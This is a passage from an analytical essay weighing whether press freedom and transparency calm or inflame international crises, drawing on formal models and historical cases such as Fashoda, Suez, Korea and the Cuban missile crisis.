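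The model then adds an extremist in one country who wants its leader to be aggressive and the foreign leader to stay peaceful. Everyone knows what the extremist wants. The extremist knows the home leader's cost and can act only by making a public statement.

If the home leader will be aggressive anyway, or is too peaceful to be moved, provoking the foreigners would only make the foreign leader more dangerous. The extremist therefore speaks out only when the home leader is wavering, which here means a cost between about 34 and 44. The foreign leader understands this, expects the wavering leader to turn aggressive, and becomes aggressive with probability 60 per cent. A home leader with a cost of 40 now does better by being aggressive too, so both leaders are right to expect aggression.

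Even after silence, the foreign leader is aggressive 35 per cent of the time instead of 33. The foreign leader infers from the silence that the home leader is not one of the waverers, all of whom would have been peaceful if there had been no extremist. Over all cases, the chance that both sides are peaceful falls from 44 to 36 per cent.

The message must be public because the extremist has no new information for the home leader, who already knows his or her own cost. The home leader reacts only because the foreign leader has also heard the message. A private message to the foreign leader would not help the extremist, since it would make that leader more aggressive without frightening the home leader into becoming more aggressive too.

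Unlike the misreading in the newspaper example, this mechanism works when everyone knows that the extremist does not speak for the government. An official denial would calm a rival that had mistaken the extremist for a minister, but it would have no effect in this model. A historian can therefore help tell the two mechanisms apart by checking whether a denial calmed the rival.

Baliga and Sjöström's result depends on several conditions. In their basic model, both leaders can always ignore the extremist, in which case the statement has no effect. They find that ignoring the extremist can become impossible when a leader gains enough popularity by answering a provocation firmly. The press may supply that popularity, much as it helps to create audience costs. But a statement that an extremist makes every day, whatever the leader's mood, conveys no information, so steady hawkish commentary should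 do less harm than a well-timed outburst.

The effect also disappears when aggression makes the other side back down. This happens in the model if a leader gains more by taking advantage of a peaceful rival than he loses by being caught unprepared. A statement that makes the foreign leader more aggressive then makes the home leader more cautious, which the extremist does not want. A pacifist can have influence instead, by staging a peace rally that makes the home leader back down and the foreign leader more aggressive. Baliga and Sjöström compare situations where aggression provokes aggression to the fears that preceded the First World War, and situations where it makes the other side back down to the lack of deterrence that preceded the Second.

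Their most useful prediction is that provocations should come when a moderate leader is undecided, and less often under a committed hawk. They cite research by Claude Berrebi and Esteban Klor, who found more terrorism in Israel when the left-wing Labor party governed, and more support for the right-wing Likud party after attacks. This fits the prediction, though a bombing is much more than a statement. Other research they cite found that Palestinian violence increased Israeli violence, while Israeli violence had no effect on Palestinian violence or possibly deterred it. The Palestinian side may therefore not have met the model's main condition.

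Evdokimov and Garfagnini (2025), in *Third-party manipulation of conflict*, tested the idea in a laboratory. Hawkish public messages made hawkish choices more likely, as the model would suggest, but the people sending them did not choose their messages strategically. Dovish messages made hawkish choices less likely. The experiment is stronger evidence that outsiders' public messages affect a conflict than it is for the model's account of when extremists speak. It also suggests that openness can help calm a conflict by letting dovish messages through.

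### Shared news and shared errors

Public information creates a different problem for allied governments, or for ministries within one government, because each wants to respond to the real danger but also to stay close to what the others do. Morris and Shin (2002) studied this combination of motives in *Social Value of Public Information*, with financial markets in mind.

Suppose each ally has a report from its own embassy, with an average squared error of 1, and all of them read the same newspaper, with an average squared error of 4. An ally that wanted only the best estimate would give the newspaper a weight of 20 per cent, which would reduce its error to 0.8. If matching the others matters three times as much as being right, each ally rationally gives the newspaper a weight of 50 per cent, because the others have read it too. Each ally's error then rises to 1.25, so the allies would have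 judged the danger more accurately without the newspaper.

The alliance's average position suffers more. With many allies, independent errors in the embassy reports largely cancel out, but every ally shares the newspaper's error. Morris and Shin acknowledge that real private reports often share errors too, which would weaken this contrast.

The harm occurs only when the public source is quite inaccurate. In this example, a newspaper improves the allies' judgement if its squared error is below 2, and Morris and Shin's formulas imply that a public source at least as accurate as the private ones always helps. Svensson (2005), in a reply also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, argued that their model actually supports transparency. The effect also reverses when people gain by acting differently from one another, because they then rely too much on private information.

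If shared news misled an alliance in this way, its members' estimates should have moved together after a prominent report and away from their own embassies' reports. *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information* (Angeletos and Pavan, 2007) finds more generally that when people want to coordinate, their behaviour becomes more sensitive to public information and more volatile.

### Learning which voices matter

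Optimists can reply that a free country has more than one newspaper. If the allies read four independent newspapers, each as unreliable as the first, their average squared error falls to 0.68, well below the 1 they would have with embassy reports alone. With two, the error is the same as with embassy reports alone. But if all four newspapers repeat the same agency report, they are no better than one, and the error stays at 1.25. This is a problem for the optimists because, as Potter and Baum point out, reporters rely heavily on officials early in a conflict, so sources may be least independent when a crisis begins.

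A rival can also learn whom to ignore. Suppose it thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a certain newspaper speaks for the government. If the newspaper does, the government acts on its demands 80 per cent of the time; if not, 20 per cent. After three demands for war and no action, the probability that the newspaper speaks for the government falls below 2 per cent. Foreign specialists can observe many such cases in an open society during quiet years, before a crisis in which a mistake could start a war.

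This kind of learning requires some initial doubt, because a government that is certain the newspaper takes orders will explain each failure to act on what it prints as deception. Learning also doesn't stop the extremist in Baliga and Sjöström's model, whom governments already identify correctly. But it should make old rivals less likely to mistake noise for policy than governments that have only recently begun to watch each other. The optimists' reply would be much weaker if experienced specialists in a long rivalry kept attributing newspaper opinions to the rival government.

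## Seven historical crises compared

Finel and Lord's "The Surprising Logic of Transparency" (1999) looked for misreadings of this kind in seven real crises and concluded that openness had often made the crises worse. In the same year, by contrast, the political scientist Stephen Van Evera wrote that "anything that makes the world more transparent will reduce the risk of war", as quoted in a brief on defence transparency by IGCC (2011), a University of California research institute.

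### Choosing and judging the cases

Finel and Lord tested whether better-informed rivals make fewer mistakes, as optimists expect, or are misled by conflicting voices, as pessimists expect. Their seven cases run from the War of 1812 to the 1969 border dispute between China and the Soviet Union, and include the Fashoda crisis of 1898, the outbreak of the First World War and the Arab-Israeli war of 1967. They chose crises in which, in their judgement, neither side wanted war. Four of the seven still led to war, according to The Wilson Quarterly.

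This rule for choosing cases favors the optimists in one respect, because better information should help most where both sides want peace. If one side is determined to fight, there may be no misunderstanding for openness to clear up, so the outbreak of war is little evidence against openness.

But the rule also excludes some cases where openness may have helped, such as a crisis in which a hostile government's own press gave its neighbours time to prepare. Also, wars between governments that both want peace usually involve some failure of communication, so anyone who studies them will find such failures whether the states are open or closed.

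Finel and Lord found one case in which a lack of openness seems to have let tensions ease. They could not tell what effect it had in 1914. That gap is awkward because July 1914 is the standard example of the spiral of fear that openness is supposed to prevent. The case is hard to judge partly because several governments, from parliamentary Britain to autocratic Russia, were trying to interpret one another's intentions at the same time.

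### Egypt and Israel, 1967

In May 1967 Egypt moved troops into the Sinai Peninsula, told United Nations peacekeepers there to leave, and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. Israel attacked on 5 June and won the war in six days. Finel and Lord treat this as a war neither government wanted. Israel could see little of what happened inside the Egyptian government, while President Gamal Abdel Nasser could follow Israeli politics in the news.

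According to Finel and Lord, some press reports emphasised Israeli leaders' more belligerent statements, while others dwelt on how divided Israelis were about their response. Nasser seemed "overwhelmed by the 'noise' of Israeli domestic politics" and presumed he could safely draw out the crisis for political gain. He had so much material that he could "see whatever he wanted" in it, and it confirmed the mistaken ideas he already had about Israel's intentions.

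However, reports of belligerent statements should have suggested to Nasser that an attack was coming, while reports of public divisions should have suggested that it was not. He apparently acted on the reports of divisions. If he had panicked and attacked first, Finel and Lord could have blamed the belligerent statements instead. Because their explanation would fit either outcome, it needs support from Egyptian records showing which reports Nasser saw and what he concluded from them.

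Bad information came from free media, but it also passed directly between closed governments. In mid-May the Soviet government wrongly told Egypt that Israel was massing troops near the Syrian border.

Nasser may have read the Israeli debate correctly and taken a gamble that failed. Suppose a leader gains 10 by prolonging a crisis if the rival holds back, but loses 100 if the rival attacks. With no news from the other country, he puts the chance of attack at 20 per cent and settles at once. If he can read the rival's press, two-thirds of the time it shows a divided country with a 5 per cent chance of attacking, and the rest of the time a united one with a 50 per cent chance. He now prolongs the crisis whenever the rival looks divided, and war breaks out in about 3 per cent of all cases. He has read the press correctly, but without it he would always have settled and there would have been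 no wars.

If prolonging the crisis were worth 40 to him instead of 10, the same press would have the opposite effect. He would always take the risk without news, and war would follow in 20 per cent of cases. News would lead him to settle whenever the rival looked united, cutting that figure to about 3 per cent. Accurate reporting therefore causes some wars if the reader would otherwise have been cautious, but prevents many if he would otherwise have been reckless. The effect of Israel's openness in 1967 depends on what Nasser would have done if Israel had been as closed as Egypt. He closed the straits, which suggests he was willing to take risks, but he could already read about Israel by then, so this doesn't show what he would have done without that news.

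### Britain and France at Fashoda, 1898

Britain and France both had parliaments and free newspapers during the Fashoda crisis. In 1896 France sent Captain Jean-Baptiste Marchand to occupy Fashoda, a strategic point on the upper Nile in Sudan. His journey of almost 4,000 miles took two years (Potter, *Jingoism, Public Opinion, and the New Imperialism*, 2014). Britain was reconquering Sudan with an army under Herbert Kitchener, who reached Fashoda in September 1898 and found the French there. The two officers agreed to wait for orders from home. The French government gave way on 3 November (Deseret News, *This week in history the French back down at Fashoda*, 2015).

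Finel and Lord argue that free newspapers gave the two governments "more room for misperception and not less". Each country's press routinely reported unauthorised views, played up belligerent statements and played down conciliatory ones. In their account, the crisis ended peacefully because the main policymakers shielded themselves from this pressure and kept up secret exchanges, and because France accepted a humiliating defeat.

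Potter gives much evidence that the newspapers amplified each other. They had little hard news from the Nile, so they filled their columns with summaries of articles from across the Channel. *Le Temps* accused the English press of a campaign of menace, and *The Times* replied that inaccurate French articles were misleading the public. In November the French paper *La Petite République* complained that "epileptic articles" in other French papers were giving English "jingoes", or warlike nationalists, an excuse for their own violence.

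The most provocative French article came from a leak by Georges Trouillot, the minister of colonies, who wanted to force the foreign minister, Théophile Delcassé, into a tougher line with the British. Trouillot gave diplomatic information to *Le Gaulois*, a right-wing newspaper, which published the strongly anti-British article on 28 September. British papers answered with strident headlines and demanded that both governments explain their policies. The governments then began publishing documents, although neither Delcassé nor the British prime minister, Lord Salisbury, had wanted to negotiate in public.

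Trouillot's aim resembled that of the extremist in Baliga and Sjöström's model, who provokes foreigners in order to make a leader at home more aggressive. He failed, since Delcassé conceded five weeks later. The free press made the leak possible, but the episode was more a quarrel between ministers than a case of foreigners mistaking outsiders for officials.

It is less clear that public anger prevented a compromise. Salisbury reportedly told the French ambassador that English opinion ruled one out. Potter considers such claims unverifiable, sees them as attempts to influence the negotiations, and concludes that newspapers did not push statesmen into imperial expansion in the 1890s. The historian Marc Trachtenberg thinks the pressure was real. *Audience Costs Theory and Its Audiences*, by Slantchev, summarises his argument that Salisbury had to go public to show a belligerent country that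 he was giving nothing away, and that after this "even minor concessions could not now be made". Private British papers showing that Salisbury had wanted to offer France something, but dropped the idea because of the newspapers, would support Trachtenberg. If Salisbury had never meant to offer anything, he was using public opinion as an excuse.

Finel and Lord's boldest claim is that without transparency the crisis "might never have occurred in the first place". The French diplomatic documents make this hard to believe, because the French project behind the crisis did not depend on a misunderstanding caused by newspapers. Field's *Fashoda Through French Eyes* traces that project to an 1893 plan, inspired by Delcassé, to plant the French flag near Fashoda. Successive French governments sent expeditions towards the Nile, hoping to use a foothold there to make Britain discuss its occupation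 of Egypt. Some officials believed that Britain would give up almost anything under pressure.

Britain had also warned France both privately and publicly. In June 1894 the British ambassador told Gabriel Hanotaux, the French foreign minister, that such an expedition would mean the gravest conflict. In March 1895 Sir Edward Grey, speaking for the Liberal government, told the House of Commons that Britain would regard it as "an unfriendly act". Hanotaux attributed much of the speech to domestic politics. A few days later the British foreign secretary privately softened the warning, telling the French ambassador that Grey had referred only to British claims.

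This episode gives some unexpected support to Finel and Lord's theory. They worry that rivals will mistake noise for official policy, but Hanotaux was inclined to treat an official warning partly as noise. That is easier to do when a country's politicians are always making speeches to please voters. But France had also disregarded the private warning, and the foreign secretary's private assurance gave it a reason to discount the public warning. More secrecy would probably not have prevented Marchand's expedition.

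Secrecy also shaped the crisis. Potter points out that Kitchener controlled the river and the telegraph line. He made Marchand wait more than a month before sending a brief report to France. The full report took more than two months to reach Paris, and by then the government had already decided to withdraw. French ministers could read every London newspaper while they waited for a full account from their own officer. The crisis is therefore hard to treat as a simple test of transparency.

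Finel and Lord make a more modest and more plausible suggestion, that a less public dispute might have ended sooner and with less bitterness. Delcassé was wavering before the newspapers became involved. On 7 September he wrote that Marchand should not push on to Fashoda, because the British capture of Khartoum and Germany's improving relations with Britain had changed the situation. The letter came too late to affect Marchand. Delcassé might have found it easier to act on his doubts without an angry public watching. But he could hardly have given up the post without asking for something in return, which Britain might have refused.

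### Did the Liberals convince France?

In *Democracy and Coercive Diplomacy* (2001), Schultz uses Fashoda as evidence that openness can prevent a war. The Liberals, then in opposition, publicly supported Salisbury's demand that France withdraw. Schultz argues that their support convinced the French government that Britain would fight, so France gave way. He calls this the "confirmatory effect", and it is consistent with his formal model, in which an opposition has reason to support only threats it expects to succeed.

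Two people close to events described the Liberals' role similarly. In his history of the Sudan campaign, partly reprinted in History Weblog's *France Withdraws from Upper Nile* (2022), Winston Churchill recalled a united country whose opposition loyally approved of the government's stand. In February 1899 Sir Henry Fowler, a leading Liberal, said his party's action had convinced France that Britain was serious, as Auckland Star's *British Affairs* reported. But Fowler was defending his party's conduct at a Liberal club, and neither man could see what was happening inside the French government.

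Both accounts accept that Britain and France had free newspapers, that the British government took a hard line, and that France retreated without a war. The accounts differ partly because Finel and Lord emphasise the mass of newspaper comment, while Schultz emphasises what the main opposition party, the Liberals, did. The Liberals may have been a reliable guide to British policy when the newspapers were not, in which case a sensible French diplomat would have listened to the Liberals and ignored the press.

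Schultz disagrees with Finel and Lord mainly about what would have happened if Britain had been a closed country. Schultz's argument implies that France would have been less sure of British resolve and might have held on longer. Finel and Lord think a quieter dispute could have ended sooner. Schultz also counts a threat that works without fighting as a success, whereas Finel and Lord stress that peace depended on one side's willingness to accept humiliation.

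Schultz (2001) asks in *Credibility confirmed*, his chapter on threats that the opposition supports, whether foreign governments notice such signals and act on them. The French records are the best place to look. They would support Schultz's explanation if they showed that diplomats reported the Liberals' speeches and ministers then raised their estimate of British resolve. If ministers changed their minds only after news of British naval movements, the speeches probably mattered less. Finel and Lord would have a stronger case if the records showed that officials treated angry newspaper articles as British policy.

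The records Field cites support the view that France backed down because of the British navy. On 11 October a secret agent described British fleet movements in the Mediterranean. On 29 October the naval attaché in London reported a military council at the War Office and said the British thought France unprepared. On 1 November the ambassador warned that Britain would give the order to fight as soon as it thought war inevitable, and could carry it out within hours. France gave way two days later. Field's account of these weeks does not mention the Liberals, but it is a short prize essay written by a graduate student in 1960, so the omission is only weak evidence that they did not influence France.

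Trachtenberg and Slantchev disagree about much else in the crisis, but both believe that British military moves, rather than the speeches and published documents, compelled the French to yield. EBSCO's *Fashoda Incident* likewise says that Delcassé thought his position hopeless against Kitchener's larger force and the British navy, while France was also preparing for a confrontation with Germany.

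The Liberals could still have had some influence. A fleet shows what a government can do, and the opposition's support shows that using it would be politically safe. The two may have reinforced each other, in which case French records that mention ships more often than speeches would not rule out Schultz's explanation.

How much the French could learn from the Liberals' support also depended on how surprising it was. When a British minister claimed in March 1898 that the country was almost unanimous on foreign policy, *The Times* complained that French newspapers were ignoring this unity. The French had some reason to discount the claim, since every government would like foreigners to think its country united. A statement from the opposition was better evidence. But the Liberals had issued the public warning of 1895 while in office, so a well-informed French diplomat would have expected them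 to support Salisbury three years later and would have learned little when they did.

Schultz's book also examines Britain's confrontation with the Boer republic of the Transvaal in South Africa in 1899, a year after Fashoda. The British government expected the opposition to object to the use of force and thought this would make its threats less credible. Schultz finds evidence that the Transvaal government noticed the dissent and thought Britain would have trouble carrying out a threat. Unlike the Fashoda crisis, this one ended in war.

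The contrast fits Schultz's theory well. Britain was about equally open in both crises, but the opposition supported the threat against France, while the government feared the opposition's dissent in the crisis with the Transvaal. The contrast does not prove the theory, because the Transvaal's independence was at stake, while France risked only a remote outpost. The comparison also partly supports Finel and Lord, because in 1899 visible disagreement in an open society made a genuine threat look weaker than it was. Schultz accepts that dissent can do this but maintains that over many crises the benefits of clearer information are larger.

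### What the choice of cases leaves out

Every dispute in Finel and Lord's study had already become a crisis. Fearon (2002) warns of selection effects when the people whose choices produce a historical case also influence its outcome. Governments decide whether to make a demand, resist it or settle quietly, and what they know about each other affects these decisions. Disputes in which openness worked well are therefore likely to end before historians would call them crises. Even if openness worsened every crisis studied, recommending secrecy could still be a mistake, because secrecy might have produced more crises.

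A study of famous crises can also be biased in favor of transparency. Governments that settle a dispute in secret may leave few public traces, so historians can easily miss some of secrecy's successes. Such a study would also overlook any press campaign that damaged relations for years without causing a crisis.

Britain and France also had a dispute over West Africa in 1898, the year of Fashoda, and the same newspapers covered both. The West African rivalry intensified early that year, and in March *The Times* accused French newspapers of encouraging their readers to dismiss British resistance to French claims there. The two governments signed an agreement on the region in June. Hostile newspapers evidently did not prevent a settlement, although nobody has shown that openness helped produce it. Britain and the United States also settled a dispute over Venezuela's border in the mid-1890s,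 after American newspapers had stirred up much ill feeling.

These examples suggest that a hostile press is common in disputes between open countries and cannot by itself explain why some become dangerous. At Fashoda, armed men from both countries were on the same ground, and one side had to leave. A better test would take all the disputes between two countries over several decades, selected without knowing how they ended, and compare periods when the press was freer with periods when it was more restricted. Ideally, the people judging how open the countries were would not know the outcomes either.

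With only seven cases, one doubtful verdict matters a great deal, and several are probably open to doubt because each depends on a guess about what would have happened with less information. The study makes a good case that openness can worsen a crisis, which is enough to refute Van Evera's claim that anything making the world more transparent reduces the risk of war. It cannot establish how often openness does so, or whether it prevents more wars than it causes.

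### Later arguments and tests

Finel and Lord reprinted their study in a collection they edited in 2000, which Comor reviewed. The book also included chapters by Schultz, subtitled "The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly", and by Douglas Van Belle, on press freedom and peace.

Lord's 2006 book, *The Perils and Promise of Global Transparency*, extends the argument beyond crises between states. Its case studies are the Rwandan genocide of 1994 and the Singaporean government's success in controlling information. Lord argued that technology, the media and international organisations can spread hatred and lies as well as weaken authoritarian governments, and predicted that growing transparency would be "at once positive and pernicious" (quoted by Aftergood).

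The broader argument no longer depends on leaders misunderstanding each other, since accurate information can also do harm if it reveals a weak neighbour or a real conflict of interest. But Rwanda and Singapore provide little evidence about whether a free press makes an international crisis worse. Propaganda that incites people to kill their neighbours is very different from newspaper coverage that lets a foreign government see a genuine debate. Aftergood, who campaigned against government secrecy, also thought the dangers of too much transparency remained rather hypothetical, because governments still controlled a great deal of information.

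In *Promoting Peace with Information*, Lindley (2006) set out to test the optimists and pessimists against each other, naming Finel and Lord among the pessimists. He examined five crises between 1814 and the 1830s that the European powers handled through the Concert of Europe, a system of joint meetings. He compared them with earlier diplomacy, which gave him a baseline that a study of isolated crises lacks. He found that greater transparency helped end two of the crises peacefully and led to peaceful standoffs in two others.

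Transparency rarely helped to end these crises by calming fears. In the winter of 1814–15, Russia was occupying Poland and Prussia was claiming Saxony. Austria, Britain and France signed a secret treaty against them on 3 January 1815, and the British foreign secretary revealed it to the tsar the next day. Russia then made Prussia back down. The disclosure worked as a threat, and it was made directly to the tsar rather than through the newspapers. Lindley found that clearer information sometimes aggravated these crises and raised the danger of war, but that governments also needed to communicate their threats to settle them. Looking only at the period when tension rose would therefore miss transparency's later role in ending a crisis.

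Lindley also studied four United Nations peacekeeping operations. In Cambodia, some voters feared that pencils in polling stations contained radio beacons that would reveal their choices to satellites. United Nations broadcasts helped dispel such rumours, and turnout reached 90 per cent. In Cyprus, where each side had watched the other for decades, peacekeepers reported whether construction along the buffer zone was a permitted repair or a forbidden fortification. In several incidents the two sides were so suspicious that the reports may have done nothing to reassure them.

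Lindley concluded that outside information helps most when people know little and their prejudices are not too strong. This weakens the hope that old rivals learn to understand each other well, since many of the most dangerous crises occur between countries that have watched each other for years. The peacekeepers in Cyprus had more success using information to make troublemakers back down, which prevented some incidents from growing.

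## What the archives show about publicity and secrecy

Finel and Lord mostly had to infer how leaders interpreted the newspapers they read. Government records can provide more direct evidence because they preserve some of what officials told each other when they believed they were speaking privately. Researchers have searched these records for evidence that leaders feared their own publics or made public threats to commit themselves, and that governments hid things to stop a conflict from growing.

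### Did leaders tie their own hands?

Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for audience costs in crises after 1945 in which a democracy threatened an authoritarian state. They graded the clarity of the threats in every such crisis involving the United States, surveyed crises involving other democracies less formally, and then studied the four cases that looked most favourable to the theory. If audience costs mattered little there, they probably mattered little elsewhere. In each case they asked whether people at home punished the leader for not carrying out a threat or just disliked the policy, and whether the threatened state had considered such punishment.

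The clearest threat came in the Suez crisis of 1956. After Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal, Britain and France gave it twelve hours to pull its forces back and let British and French troops occupy positions along the canal. When Egypt refused, the two allies bombed its airfields and landed a small force, then stopped on 6 November under American financial pressure. British voters hardly punished the prime minister, Anthony Eden, for retreating. A few days after the ceasefire, 53 per cent agreed with his handling of the crisis. Eden resigned in January because of ill health, and his party increased its majority at the next election. In September more Britons had opposed an ultimatum than supported one, so backing down gave many of them what they wanted.

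President Jimmy Carter fared worse. In April 1980, five months after Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran, he said that military action was the only step left if new sanctions failed. A rescue mission failed a week later, he ordered no attack, and he lost the election in November. But Snyder and Borghard found no direct complaints that he had broken his word. Americans thought him weak, but 58 per cent had already wanted stronger action in January, before he made the threat. The evidence is weaker than for Suez because pollsters never asked about the gap between Carter's threats and his actions.

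In these cases, no public that opposed force punished a leader for failing to use it. Leaders also avoided the kind of threat the theory requires. Snyder and Borghard cite an earlier study of twentieth-century crises by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, who found no threat that created a commitment the leader did not already have. Leaders preferred warnings of "grave consequences", which left them a way out.

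These findings weaken audience-cost theory more than they weaken the case against openness, which requires only that publics punish compromise. The same cases contain a good deal of evidence for that. Hawkish opinion helped push Carter into threats he was reluctant to carry out. In 1959, Indian Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru published his correspondence with China about the two countries' disputed border. He reportedly told a colleague that he would lose office if he gave up territory. The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow concluded that Nehru was trapped by the anger he had stirred up.

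Snyder and Borghard doubt this because Nehru dominated Indian politics and ordered troops into the disputed area at the end of 1960, when public interest in the border had died down. They think he and the public simply agreed that China was an aggressor and that India would win. If so, publicity spread his mistaken confidence but did not trap him.

Trachtenberg reached similar conclusions in a 2012 article on about a dozen crises between great powers. *Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences* (Slantchev, 2012) summarises his argument that democratic leaders avoid binding themselves in public because they want to keep their options open, and that when leaders do take a public stand, their opponents do not conclude that those leaders cannot back down. Trachtenberg also argues that other factors better explain the outcomes of the crises.

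Trachtenberg later applied the argument to Vietnam in a forum, *Audience Costs and the Vietnam War* (McAllister, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2014). He recommended choosing cases where historians with no stake in the theory describe something like an audience cost. President John F. Kennedy's strong public language about South Vietnam was such a case, and Trachtenberg argued that Kennedy never felt bound to prevent its defeat whatever it took. Bronwyn Lewis argued much the same about Richard Nixon. One commentator, Richard Betts, was only "half convinced", because a president can plan to withdraw without victory and still be unwilling to accept defeat.

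### Costs that leaders avoid paying

Schultz replies to all this work that leaders can foresee which threats would ruin them if they backed down, so they make those threats only when they mean to fight. The larger the audience cost, the less often anyone will see a leader incur it. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2018), in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, trace the description of audience costs as the "dark matter" of political science to Schultz's 2012 article.

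Snyder and Borghard answer that a threat conveys resolve only if the leader runs some risk of punishment. They add that leaders do sometimes back down, as at Suez, so researchers can study what happens next. But the leaders who back down may be the ones who expected to escape punishment. Eden's mild treatment after Suez is therefore weak evidence about what would have happened to a leader who was too afraid to bluff.

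Slantchev adds that Trachtenberg's main claims are hard to reconcile. If leaders avoid clear public threats because such threats would bind them, their opponents would be foolish to ignore the threats they do make. One of Trachtenberg's own cases, the Moroccan crisis of 1911, also seems to contain an audience cost. The German foreign secretary, Kiderlen, aroused nationalist feeling with his threats, and the government then suffered heavy political damage for accepting what looked like a humiliating defeat.

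The evidence that opponents took no notice is also thin in places. For the confrontation between Britain and Russia in 1878, it comes from the Russian ambassador in London, who advised his government not to be provoked by British belligerence. Slantchev points out that this is weak evidence of what the government believed. Russia gave way, and the ambassador's career ended in disgrace.

It seems fairly well established that leaders rarely bind themselves in public on purpose. It is much less certain whether rivals notice when leaders do become bound. If Schultz is right, a free press also discourages leaders from making reckless threats, a benefit that no archive records.

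### Secrecy as restraint in Korea

What governments hide from the public is some evidence of what they think publicity would make more dangerous. The political scientist Austin Carson developed this idea in *Secret Wars* (2018), where his most striking case is the Korean War. From November 1950, Soviet pilots fought American aircraft over North Korea. Moscow disguised its jets with Chinese or North Korean markings and kept them away from territory where the Americans might capture a pilot. American intelligence heard Russian on the radio and knew who was flying, but Washington also kept quiet.

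In Carson's account, both governments wanted to confine the war to Korea. American officials feared that voters would demand retaliation if they learned that Soviet pilots were killing Americans. By taking such trouble to hide its pilots, Moscow also showed Washington that it did not want a wider war, and Washington's silence showed Moscow the same. Because the public knew little while each government had fairly good information about the other, the case is an argument against publicity but not for keeping rivals ignorant.

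The effect of publicity is harder to judge. President Harry Truman already faced demands from General Douglas MacArthur and many Republicans to carry the war into China. News of the Soviet pilots would have strengthened those demands and probably made escalation more likely. Yet Truman resisted them, and dismissed MacArthur, after China had openly sent a huge army into Korea that killed far more Americans than the Soviet pilots did. His restraint after another great power had openly joined the war suggests that he could have withstood the pressure from news of the pilots too.

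### Cuba: a week of secrecy and a hidden trade

Kennedy learned on 16 October 1962 that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. He told the public on 22 October, when he announced a naval blockade. In between, he and a group of advisers known as ExComm debated in secret, and he taped many of the meetings.

The transcripts that Snyder and Borghard quote show Kennedy and his advisers repeatedly worrying about the American public's reaction. On the first day of the Cuban missile crisis, Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, called the missiles primarily "a domestic political problem". Two days later, the treasury secretary passed a colleague a note warning that the Republicans might win the House of Representatives if the missiles stayed. The day after Kennedy's broadcast, he and his brother Robert, the attorney general, agreed that Congress would have impeached the president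 if he had done nothing.

Kennedy also regretted a threat he had made on 4 September, after a Republican senator publicised rumours of Soviet missiles. He had warned that "the gravest issues would arise" if offensive missiles appeared in Cuba. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later said that they issued the warning because of domestic politics and did not seriously expect the Soviets to put them there. On 16 October Kennedy remarked that he should have said America didn't care, because doing nothing after such a warning would increase the risks. This comes close to an audience cost, although he may have been thinking of the audience in Moscow. McNamara thought the warning was vague enough for a blockade to satisfy it.

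The episode partly supports the sceptics, because open political competition drew Kennedy into a public commitment that he did not expect to have to keep. But the public was less warlike than politicians feared. Before the crisis, 70 per cent of Americans wanted tougher action against Cuba, by which they meant measures to "starve them out" rather than war.

If news of the missiles had leaked on the first day, demands for an attack would have reached Kennedy before his advisers had considered the alternatives. Senator Richard Russell, whom he briefed just before the broadcast, urged him to assemble a force and "clean out that situation". Robert Kennedy also worried that the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, might announce the missiles first, committing Moscow to keeping them. The week of secrecy therefore probably reduced the danger. Secrecy may not have been decisive, because Kennedy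 had his own reasons for caution. He told his advisers that America's allies thought the United States "slightly demented" about Cuba and would not want to risk a major war over it.

In the settlement, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, withdrew the Soviet missiles from Cuba. Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey. He wanted the second promise kept secret mainly because America's allies might think he had traded away their protection to make America safer.

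Khrushchev had already proposed the Turkish trade in public. One of his assistants recalled that nobody in Moscow had realised this would make things harder for the White House. The publicity did put pressure on the American government not to compromise, but it also made the offer harder to refuse. Robert Kennedy observed that an ordinary person would find the offer reasonable and would wonder why America had turned it down and then bombed Cuba.

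A public missile trade might have worked. Kennedy expected the allies to accept it once they understood that an attack on Cuba could bring Soviet retaliation against them. In 1987 Dean Rusk, his secretary of state, disclosed that Kennedy had made plans for the United Nations to propose the trade publicly as a last resort. If Rusk remembered correctly, secrecy made the deal easier for Kennedy but was not essential to it.

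Khrushchev made poor use of the information that American openness gave him. He consulted no specialists on the United States. Gromyko warned him that putting missiles in Cuba would cause a "political explosion" in the United States, but he went ahead. He expected Kennedy to keep any discovery quiet until after the November elections, by which time the missiles would be ready to fire. Slantchev objects that Trachtenberg brushes Gromyko's warning aside. The warning suggests that at least one senior Soviet official understood American politics quite well, and that the mistake was in how Khrushchev treated advice.

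### Noise from inside governments

The noise that Casler and Jost study comes from a government's own officials, who may misunderstand what their leader wants, lack instructions, or prefer to say something else. Casler and Jost expect less of this noise where leaders and officials meet regularly and follow settled procedures. They call such institutions "open", meaning open within the government. Both democracies and dictatorships can have or lack this kind of openness.

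Two Indian crises provide a test of the argument. Records from six countries make it possible to follow messages from the leader who sent them to the leader who received them. In the summer of 1962 Nehru wanted talks with China about the border. He said so at a press conference and in parliament in June, and hinted that Chinese troops need not withdraw first. But his foreign ministry sent the Chinese embassy nine notes that month, and none repeated the offer.

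In late July the Indian defence minister, Krishna Menon, met the Chinese foreign minister during a conference in Geneva. The Chinese proposed a joint statement promising further talks. Menon had no instructions, so he cabled Delhi. Nehru approved the statement, but his reply came after the Chinese delegation had left. Premier Zhou Enlai concluded that Nehru did not want to negotiate, and when India offered talks again a few days later, Chinese officials thought the offer was insincere. China attacked on 20 October.

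After the war India reformed its procedures so that a single cabinet committee brought together the officials responsible for diplomacy and defence. During the war with Pakistan in 1965, the committee met almost daily. Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri was willing to withdraw from captured territory but would not negotiate over India's claim to Kashmir, and Indian officials gave the same account to everyone who asked. Pakistan's president, Ayub Khan, at first expected India to keep its gains. By 31 December he was telling his cabinet that India might withdraw but would not yield on Kashmir. He was right, and the two countries made peace at Tashkent in January 1966.

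India was a democracy with a free press in both years, so press freedom cannot explain why its messages were confusing in 1962 and clear in 1965. In the first crisis, the public channel was more accurate than the official one. Chinese diplomats reported on Indian newspapers' discussion of Nehru's June remarks, and before Geneva they saw a chance to negotiate, but the official notes omitted his offer. Newspapers were useful again in January 1966, when they printed photographs of Indian and Pakistani generals greeting each other warmly. British diplomats took these as a sign that India wanted better relations.

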